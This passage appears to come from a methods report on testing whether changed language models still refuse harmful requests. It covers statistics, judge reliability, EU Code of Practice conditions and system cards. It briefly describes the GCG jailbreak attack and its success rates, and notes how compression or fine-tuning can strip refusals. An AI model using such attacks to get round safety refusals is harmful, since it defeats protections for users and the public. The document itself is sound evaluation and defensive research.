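Scores on about half of the safety tests largely tracked general capability. Ren and colleagues see this as a problem, because a developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The result is also weak evidence that capability scores can predict refusals, because the strong positive correlations are for tests of knowledge and response quality. The three jailbreak tests, which come closest to measuring refusals, have weak negative correlations with capability. With 26 unrelated models, chance would produce a correlation beyond ±0.39 about one time in 20, so the two jailbreak correlations within that range are compatible with no link.

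On WMDP, models with lower general capability also showed less hazardous knowledge, so a low general capability score is some evidence that a model lacks such knowledge.

#### Why it doesn't carry over to one changed model

Even a strong correlation between capability and safety scores across models is weak evidence of what happens when a developer changes a single model. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on capability and 50, 70 and 90 on safety, a perfect correlation. A developer then fine-tunes the middle model, and its capability stays at 60 while its safety falls from 70 to 45. The original correlation does not rule this out. Larger models tend to come from developers who also spend more on data and safety training, which can raise both scores together, but an update to one model can change one score without the other.

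Calibration is a real example. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gaps between a model's stated probabilities and the outcomes. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between this score and accuracy across chat models. Yet halving a model's logits makes it less confident in its answers without changing which answer comes first, so its Brier score changes while its accuracy stays the same. Ren and colleagues warn that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on one model, but mostly reflects accuracy when they compare different models.

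A correlation of 0.8 also leaves considerable uncertainty. If two scores are jointly normal, knowing one reduces the standard deviation of the other only to √(1 − 0.8²) = 60% of its original value. A developer who knew only a new model's capability score could roughly estimate its result on ETHICS, but could tell almost nothing about its resistance to jailbreaks.

### When a capability test still works as an alarm

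A falling capability score is more informative than a steady one. If the score drops after a change that should not have affected the model's skills, something has gone wrong, and refusals may have weakened too. Random damage often affects both skills and refusals. When Wei and colleagues removed 10% of the weights at random, average accuracy fell below 50% and resistance to harmful requests weakened noticeably.

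Capability tests also help testers interpret a safety score. The Qwen models that answered harmful requests with a single letter got harmfulness scores that made them look dangerous, though they had not become so. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of responses to safety prompts, which is high when the text is incoherent. They also suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format of the task the model was trained on, so that a model that now answers only with letters can answer them sensibly.

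Capability tests can miss a problem, however. Neither Anthropic's benchmarks nor its safety evaluations detected the decline that Claude users noticed in August 2025. Passing a capability test is therefore a poor reason to skip the safety tests, though the test is easy to run and failing it is a reason to stop a release.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

European rules let developers rely partly on comparisons like this. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

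The chapter deals with four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. For each risk, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Three conditions apply:

1. The developer does not "reasonably foresee any materially different systemic risk scenario" for the new model.
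2. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no differences, including in the model's tendencies and safety measures, from which it could reasonably expect a "material increase in the systemic risk". There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

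The text of the Code on artificialintelligenceact.eu also specifies that the benchmarks must measure both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk.

The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. The developer must also have enough information about the model and no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. If the model later loses its status as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the assessments that the comparison had replaced.

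Under the Code, a developer whose model qualifies for a given risk does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its safety report and does not have to publish a summary of the report.

#### Do the conditions cover lost refusals?

The benchmark condition is about whether a model is able to give dangerous help. If a new model knows no more about pathogens than a reference model whose risks are acceptable, it probably can't give more dangerous help than the reference model could. This reasoning holds only if the reference model's risks would be acceptable even without its refusals.

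A damaged model meets this condition more easily than an undamaged one. If compression lowers a model's benchmark scores by 3 points and removes a fifth of its refusals, the scores are still "lower than or equal to" the original's. The outcome then depends on the third condition, which mentions safety measures but covers known differences, and a developer who hasn't tested refusals may not know that they have weakened. A regulator could reply that research has made such losses foreseeable after fine-tuning, but this would be harder to argue about a change of serving software.

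Other parts of the Code narrow this gap by requiring developers to test how well their safety measures work, including against jailbreaks. The more the decision to release a model depends on those measures, the more thorough the tests must be. Developers exempt from using outside evaluators still have this duty, so a model whose safety rests on refusals should face refusal tests, though possibly only the developer's own. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed a framework that goes further by combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks.

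Noise alone can also make a model fail the benchmark condition. Suppose a developer compares two identical models on five benchmarks, and repeated runs of each benchmark have a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two runs of the same benchmark then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The table shows how often the second model would fail the condition by chance.

| Increase that counts as negligible | Chance that an identical model fails |
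|---|---|
| 0 points | 97% |
| 1 point | 75% |
| 3 points | 8% |

A wide tolerance avoids these false alarms but misses real increases. The Code gives no figure for the tolerance, but it calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error, which would mean requiring scores clearly below the reference when measurements are noisy. Averaging repeated runs would reduce the noise, making it easier to avoid false alarms without missing real increases.

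### When must a developer test a changed model again?

Under the Code, a developer must carry out a full risk assessment before it first releases a model. It must update the safety report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. Changes that could undermine the case include further training, access to new tools and more computing power per response. If a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the developer must complete a new full assessment before releasing the changed version.

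The Code also requires its signatories, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to each write a safety framework that specifies when they will run lighter tests between full assessments. Each company chooses its own trigger points, which can depend on factors such as time, training compute, stage of development or number of users. Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if, for example, their safety measures have become materially less effective.

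Much depends on how "materially" is interpreted. The Code's examples don't include compression or a change of serving program, but the list is open-ended and a large loss of refusals would clearly qualify. A developer has to know whether a model's tendencies have changed before it can decide whether to reassess them. The lighter tests could show this if they included harmful requests, and an automated refusal test costs little. A developer that used only capability benchmarks to decide when to reassess could miss the changes that matter most here.

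People outside the company that develops a model often can't tell when it has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that the company can change the model's weights, system prompt, misuse filters or serving software without notice and keep the same public name. A published refusal rate may then describe a system that no longer exists. They argue that evaluators need a way to tie each finding to the system they tested.

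## How should a test be run so that its result holds?

Testers can check whether a change to a model affected its refusals by giving the same prompts to the old and new versions and comparing the outcomes prompt by prompt. They should also run the old version twice, because some outcomes will differ even when nothing has changed.

### A before-and-after test

Suppose a company plans to replace a model with a compressed version and wants to know whether the compressed version still refuses the requests that the original refused. It collects 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that resemble them and 1,000 capability questions. Each step in the table controls a different source of error.

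| Step | Error it controls |
|---|---|
| Run the same prompts on both versions | One version getting easier prompts than the other |
| Run the old version again, unchanged | Mistaking flips from rounding, sampling or the judge for effects of compression |
| Write each request in several wordings | A result that holds for only one phrasing |
| Take several responses at the temperature users get | Missing answers that the model gives only some of the time |
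| Include harmless requests and capability questions | Mistaking a model that refuses everything for a safe one, or general damage for a loss of refusals |
| Use the serving program, batch settings, system prompt and filters of the real product | Testing a system that no user will reach |
| Grade all responses together with one judge | A change in the judge between the two runs |

Rerunning a test unchanged can give noticeably different results. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 benchmark questions in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. Running the same command again flipped 1.31% of the scores between right and wrong. Changing only the type of GPU, the number of GPUs or the serving program flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. A rerun on an idle server may underestimate this noise, so reruns are better done at a different time and under a realistic load.

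Kadadekar recommends the same pairing of safety and capability items for tests of batching, run at the batch setting that users get. He also recommends reporting the direction of rare flips separately from the overall result, because the total can show no effect even when those few flips mostly go one way.

With five wordings per prompt, five responses per wording and three runs, the full design requires 225,000 responses for 3,000 prompts. Taking only one response per wording reduces this to 45,000. The tester can then no longer separate the effect of wording from that of sampling, but the average for each prompt still reflects both.

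### Counting the flips

The analysis is simplest with one wording and one response per request. Suppose the 1,000 harmful requests give this result:

| | New version refuses | New version answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version refuses** | 930 | 24 |
| **Old version answers** | 10 | 36 |

The refusal rate fell from 95.4% to 94.0%. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, asks whether chance could explain the drop. It ignores the 966 requests with the same outcome in both runs and looks only at the 34 flips. If the two versions refuse equally often, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of 24 or more heads in 34 tosses is

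p = Σ C(34, k) / 2³⁴ for k = 24 to 34 = 0.012

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. A company that would have been equally interested in a rise should double the figure, to 0.024.

A confidence interval shows how large the loss might be. If b is the number of lost refusals, c the number of new ones and N the number of requests, the drop and its standard error are

d = (b − c) / N

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

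Here d is 1.4 percentage points and SE is 0.58, so the 95% interval, d ± 1.96 × SE, runs from 0.3 to 2.5 points. The interval excludes zero, so the loss is probably real. It is also probably smaller than 3 points, and the same data would pass an equivalence test with a 3-point margin.

Treating the two runs as if they had used different requests would raise the standard error to 1.0 point. The interval would then run from −0.6 to 3.4, and the company might conclude that nothing had happened.

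Kübler and colleagues used a one-sided McNemar test to compare changed versions of Llama-3.1-8B with the original. The p-values below pool all the benchmarks.

| Change | Change in accuracy (points) | Scores that flipped | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | +0.02 | 1.31% | 0.63 |
| A100 GPUs instead of H100 | +0.14 | 2.73% | 0.92 |
| 8-bit floating-point weights and activations | +0.04 | 8.71% | 0.60 |
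| 8-bit key-value cache and attention | −0.79 | 9.03% | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.63% | Below 0.00001 |

The two 8-bit versions flipped almost the same share of scores, but only one became less accurate. Kübler and colleagues therefore advise testers to judge a change by the direction of its flips, meaning whether scores go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They add that nobody can predict how many flips a harmless change should cause, but if the model has not got worse, the flips should split evenly between the two directions.

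This is good advice for accuracy but not enough for refusals, because gaining one refusal doesn't make up for losing another. For example, McNemar's test would not have revealed a problem with Mixtral's 4-bit cache, because the refusal rate held steady despite the 40 lost refusals.

A second McNemar test can detect this by comparing the new version's changes with those in a rerun of the old version. For each request, the tester records whether the outcome from the old version's first run changed in the rerun, and whether it changed in the new version. Suppose 12 requests changed in the rerun and 34 in the new version, with 8 changing in both. Then 4 changed only in the rerun and 26 only in the new version. If the new version were no different from another rerun, 26 or more of these 30 requests would change only in the new version about 3 times in 100,000.

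### How many prompts are enough?

For an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

N = 7.85 × f / δ²

prompts, where f is the share of outcomes that flip. If 3% flip, detecting a 1-point change takes about 2,400 prompts, and detecting half a point takes about 9,400. Noise that flips outcomes in both directions raises f and so makes the test less sensitive. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that comparisons of 4-bit and full-precision models routinely use too few questions, and proposes working out the smallest detectable change beforehand.

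Very rare flips are harder still. At Kadadekar's corrected rate for batching, 0.16%, a test with 500 prompts would produce 0.8 flips on average and would have a 45% chance of producing none. The number needed for a 95% chance of at least one flip is

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.0016) ≈ 1,900

A single flip is little evidence of how often flips occur or in which direction. Even if every flip went from refusal to answer, a one-sided McNemar test would need at least five flips to reach the 5% level, which would take about 3,100 prompts on average. Estimating the rate to within about 25% (one standard error) would take 16 flips, or 10,000 prompts.

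Kübler and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times at temperature 0.3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the test almost in half but kept 86% of the flips in a 4-bit version and 89% in the version with an 8-bit cache.

For refusals, the shortcut is safer when the change is small, such as a new batch size. After fine-tuning or heavy compression, a tester most needs to check the requests that the old version always refused, and the shortcut would remove them. A trimmed set also can't be used to estimate the overall refusal rate, because it consists mostly of borderline requests.

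### Why 20 responses to one prompt are not 20 prompts

A tester who takes 20 responses to each of 100 requests has 2,000 responses but still only 100 requests. If the model always refuses a request, the second refusal adds almost nothing to the first. When testers estimate an average refusal rate, the responses are worth about as much as this number of separate prompts:

effective number = m × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

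Here m is the number of prompts, k the number of responses to each, and ρ the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. With ρ = 0.5, the 2,000 responses give about as much information as one response to each of 190 prompts, and sampling more responses to the same prompts would never raise that figure above 200. Entering all 2,000 responses into a McNemar test as separate pairs would therefore make the result look far more certain than it is.

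The remedy is to calculate one number per request, such as the share of its responses that are refusals, and compare those numbers between versions. Different wordings of a request count as one request. For results that are not simply yes or no, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test. In the usual paired form, a program randomly swaps the labels "old" and "new" for whole requests, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this thousands of times to estimate how often chance produces a difference as large as the observed one.

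Confidence intervals should also account for related responses. In *JudgeSense*, a study of how rewording affects judges, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) drew items at random, keeping all of each item's responses together, and recalculated the result 2,000 times. Their 250 items about search results covered only 50 topics, and items on the same topic may be related, so they repeated the analysis by topic and reached the same conclusions.

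For a fixed budget, adding requests usually improves the estimate of an average more than collecting extra responses to each request. Extra responses are worth collecting to measure how consistently the model refuses particular requests.

### Errors in the grading

A judge's mistakes can easily outnumber rare flips. If a judge mislabels 1% of responses, independently in each run, a test with 1,900 prompts will have about 38 false flips, compared with 3 real ones if the real rate is 0.16%. People should therefore read the flipped responses, as in Kadadekar's review, where only 17 of 63 apparent flips were real. There are usually few enough to read them all, ideally without knowing which version produced which response. The reviewers should also read a random sample of the other responses to look for flips that the judge missed.

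Some judge models give inconsistent verdicts because testers never set the models' temperature. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source program for safety tests from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program called its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider used its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on borderline items reached about 50%, so some verdicts split almost evenly between pass and fail.

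Setting the temperature to 0 made verdicts vary less between runs, but between one and two of seven borderline items still received different verdicts, even when the judge could choose only its top token. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers. Seven items chosen for being borderline can't show how often verdicts change on ordinary responses, but they do show that a pass or fail from a single run can be due to chance.

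Other studies also found that the stability of verdicts depends on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate of GPT-4o mini's verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1 mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on tests that compare two models' answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one test, while the least stable judge changed up to 9.7%.

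With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, about 5% of verdicts flipped, but no model moved into or out of the top places in any of the ten runs. Much of the uncertainty about neighbouring places in the ranking came from the limited number of prompts, so even a perfectly consistent judge would not remove it. Ayyagari recommends running a judge at least five times and publishing its flip rate.

Averaging reduces random errors but not a consistent bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that judges gave very repeatable scores to essays, but that each judge was too strict or too lenient in its own way, so running the same judge more often would not correct its scores.

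#### Rewording the judge's instructions

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions. They gave 880 items to 25 judges with two versions of the instructions, for example "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge also saw each version twice. The cost of rewording is

ΔJSS = agreement between wordings − agreement between identical repeats

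Claude Haiku, for instance, gave the same coherence rating in 99.8% of identical repeats but in 79.2% of reworded cases, so rewording lowered agreement by 20.6 percentage points. The table shows the average drop across the judges whose verdicts were repeatable enough to compare.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| How coherent is this summary? | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
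| Is this statement true? | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Which response is better? | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Which passage is more relevant? | A or B | 3.4 points |

Converting the coherence ratings to "high" or "low" removed about 59% of the loss on that task, because many of the changes were between neighbouring ratings. A safety test will therefore be more stable if its judge chooses between a few clearly defined labels. However, none of the four tasks involved labelling refusals. The most similar task is probably answering yes-or-no questions about facts, but the boundary between refusal and partial compliance is less clear than that between true and false.

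The subtraction can also make an inconsistent judge look insensitive to wording. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 5.4 points of agreement on coherence, but its judgments matched in just 67% of identical repeats, which left little agreement for a change in wording to remove. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret results where self-agreement is below 90%.

An earlier version of the benchmark was withdrawn partly because one template reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made judges look inconsistent. The new version passes automatic checks for such errors, but no independent reviewer has confirmed that the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs require the same judgement.

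In a before-and-after test, keeping the judge's instructions fixed cancels much of its bias, because the judge makes the same kind of error in both runs. This fails if the change being tested also affects the style of the responses, as compression sometimes does, because the judge may then recognise fewer refusals. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which audited judges against 6,642 human-checked labels, concludes that the usual ways of validating judges do not account for differences in style between models. Testers should therefore check a sample from each version by hand. In *LLM judges on trial*, the UK's AI Security Institute describes a statistical framework that estimates a judge's reliability together with the main test's result.

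### When testers can't set the temperature

Temperature 0 is no longer available for some leading models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets the temperature to a value other than the default, as Opus 4.7 did. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5 and processes the request anyway. A tester using OpenRouter could therefore report results "at temperature 0" that came from ordinary sampling.

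The same problem affects judges. In *JudgeSense*, 24 judges ran at temperature 0 while Opus 4.7 ran at its default. Where testers can't control the temperature, they can measure the noise only by collecting repeated responses and rerunning the test unchanged. They should also log the settings that the service actually applied.

A test can still be valid without this control. Users of these services can't choose greedy decoding either, so responses at the default setting are closer to what they receive. Average safety results may also depend little on temperature. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise by several countries' AI safety institutes, the Korean institute tested an AI agent five times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. It found no significant difference between temperatures with either of two judges, although results on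 single tasks can change even when the average is stable.

Other defaults can affect a comparison more. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that the default effort, which controls how much the model thinks, is medium for Opus 5.5 but was high for Opus 5. A tester who changed only the model's name would therefore change the effort too. Setting the same effort for both does not make them fully comparable, since Opus 5.5 tends to think more at a given level. Opus 5.5 also has a safety classifier for biology, besides the one for cybersecurity. A rise in refusals of biology questions could come from this classifier, so testers should record whether the classifier or the model caused each refusal and check whether an optional fallback sent the request to another model.

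### Are larger tests worth the cost?

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that many safety tests are too noisy to show which attacks or defences work best. Common collections contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use only some of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 42% to 58%.

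Small technical choices also affect results. The researchers ran GCG, an attack that searches for text that makes a model comply, against Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable setups. The attack succeeded 47% of the time without a system prompt and 71% to 85% of the time with one, depending on the chat template, the number format and the rules for permitted tokens. The researchers also had two popular judges grade about 5.3 million responses. The gap between the judges' results varied widely by model and reached 24 percentage points, so a comparison of two models could depend on the choice of judge.

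Proposed remedies include larger prompt sets, full documentation of settings, more than one judge and a manual check of about 100 responses for each new method. They also include sampling several responses under realistic settings instead of relying on greedy decoding, and reporting over-refusal alongside safety.

Beyer and colleagues also present objections to their own proposals. The main one is the amount of computing required. With standard settings, GCG runs the model 256,000 times for each prompt, so using ten times as many prompts would exclude many university researchers. Small tests also let researchers try ideas quickly, and 50 prompts are enough to show that an attack almost always works. In a 2024 study, 100 carefully chosen questions gave a good estimate of a model's score on all of MMLU. AI research has also made progress in other areas despite flawed measures.

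Cost is a convincing objection for research on attacks but much less so for ordinary refusal tests, which need only one or a few responses per prompt. Small samples are also a poor fit for before-and-after tests, where a loss of 1 or 2 points may matter. A set of 100 questions that predicts a total score can't show which of thousands of requests a model has started to answer.

#### One fixed protocol

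Results are easier to compare if everyone uses the same prompt and settings. If each team chose its own ten wordings, nobody could tell whether two scores differed because of the models or the wordings. But a single fixed prompt can favour one model by accident, and developers can tune their models to it. Beyer and colleagues describe a similar problem with a defence that researchers trained against GCG. The defence also resisted other attacks that aimed for the same opening words in the model's reply, but it remained vulnerable to one that worked differently.

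Testers can run a fixed set of variations instead of choosing one. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025), a framework from the chip company Nvidia, does this for capability tests. It tested nine open models with the same ten prompts, five random seeds at temperature 0.7 and several orders of the answer options. The framework reports the range of accuracy and a consistency rate, which is the share of pairs of answers to the same question that agree. If eight of ten answers are B and two are C, 29 of the 45 pairs agree, a rate of 64%.

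The range can change how two models compare. Depending on the order of the answer options, Llama-3.1's 405-billion-parameter model led the 70-billion-parameter one on MMLU-Pro by 1 point (70.5% to 69.5%) or by 12 (75% to 63%). Nalbandyan and colleagues left one of their ten prompts, which demanded a single letter, out of their analysis because it lowered every model's score so much. Even a fixed set therefore depends on somebody's choice of prompts. The computing required also limited them to three datasets. A refusal test could copy the approach with a fixed, published set of wordings for each request, plus a private set that developers can't train on.

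### Repeatable runs or averages?

Software that fixes the order of additions makes a greedy run repeatable, so the unchanged rerun produces no flips in the model's text. Any difference between the old and new versions must then come from the change. An engineer looking for a bug can reproduce each flip and find the first token that differs.

A flip is not necessarily important. If two outcomes are nearly tied for a request, almost any change to the weights would have flipped the result, and another equally small change might have flipped it back. Repeatable runs show only one outcome for such requests, so the tester still needs a baseline, such as the number of flips caused by adding a harmless space to the prompt.

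Software that makes results repeatable can hide the effect being tested. When Kadadekar reran the batching test with such software, every label change disappeared. A company whose servers run the standard software would have learned nothing from that rerun about how its own service behaves.

It is better to average a published refusal rate over several responses, wordings and server loads, because users encounter all of that variation. To find out why two versions differ, repeatable runs work better. A company could use them on each new build and save the larger averaged test for releases.

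### What system cards report

In system cards, the documents that accompany new models, developers often compare a model's refusal results with those of the previous version. In its 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses and describes the model's performance on a group of safety tests as comparable to that of Opus 4.8. The number of prompts, the number of responses to each and the noise between runs determine whether "comparable" rules out a loss of 1 point or only a loss of 5.

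Cards do show why testers need to measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Anthropic's coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more of the legitimate ones. If the card had reported only the first result, readers would not have seen that drawback.

The system prompt can also change the result. In the card for Fable 5.1, the share of responses that were not harmless was about 11 times as high without the consumer product's system prompt as with it. A reader who knew only one of these figures could badly misjudge the model's behaviour in the other setting.

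The number of prompts matters just as much for rates this close to 100%. If a model responds harmlessly to 99.5% of 1,000 separate prompts, it fails on five, and the 95% interval runs from about 98.8% to 99.8%. With 20,000 prompts, the interval narrows to between 99.4% and 99.6%. If a later model scored 99.2% on a test of the same size, that score would be compatible with no change at 1,000 prompts but clearly worse at 20,000.
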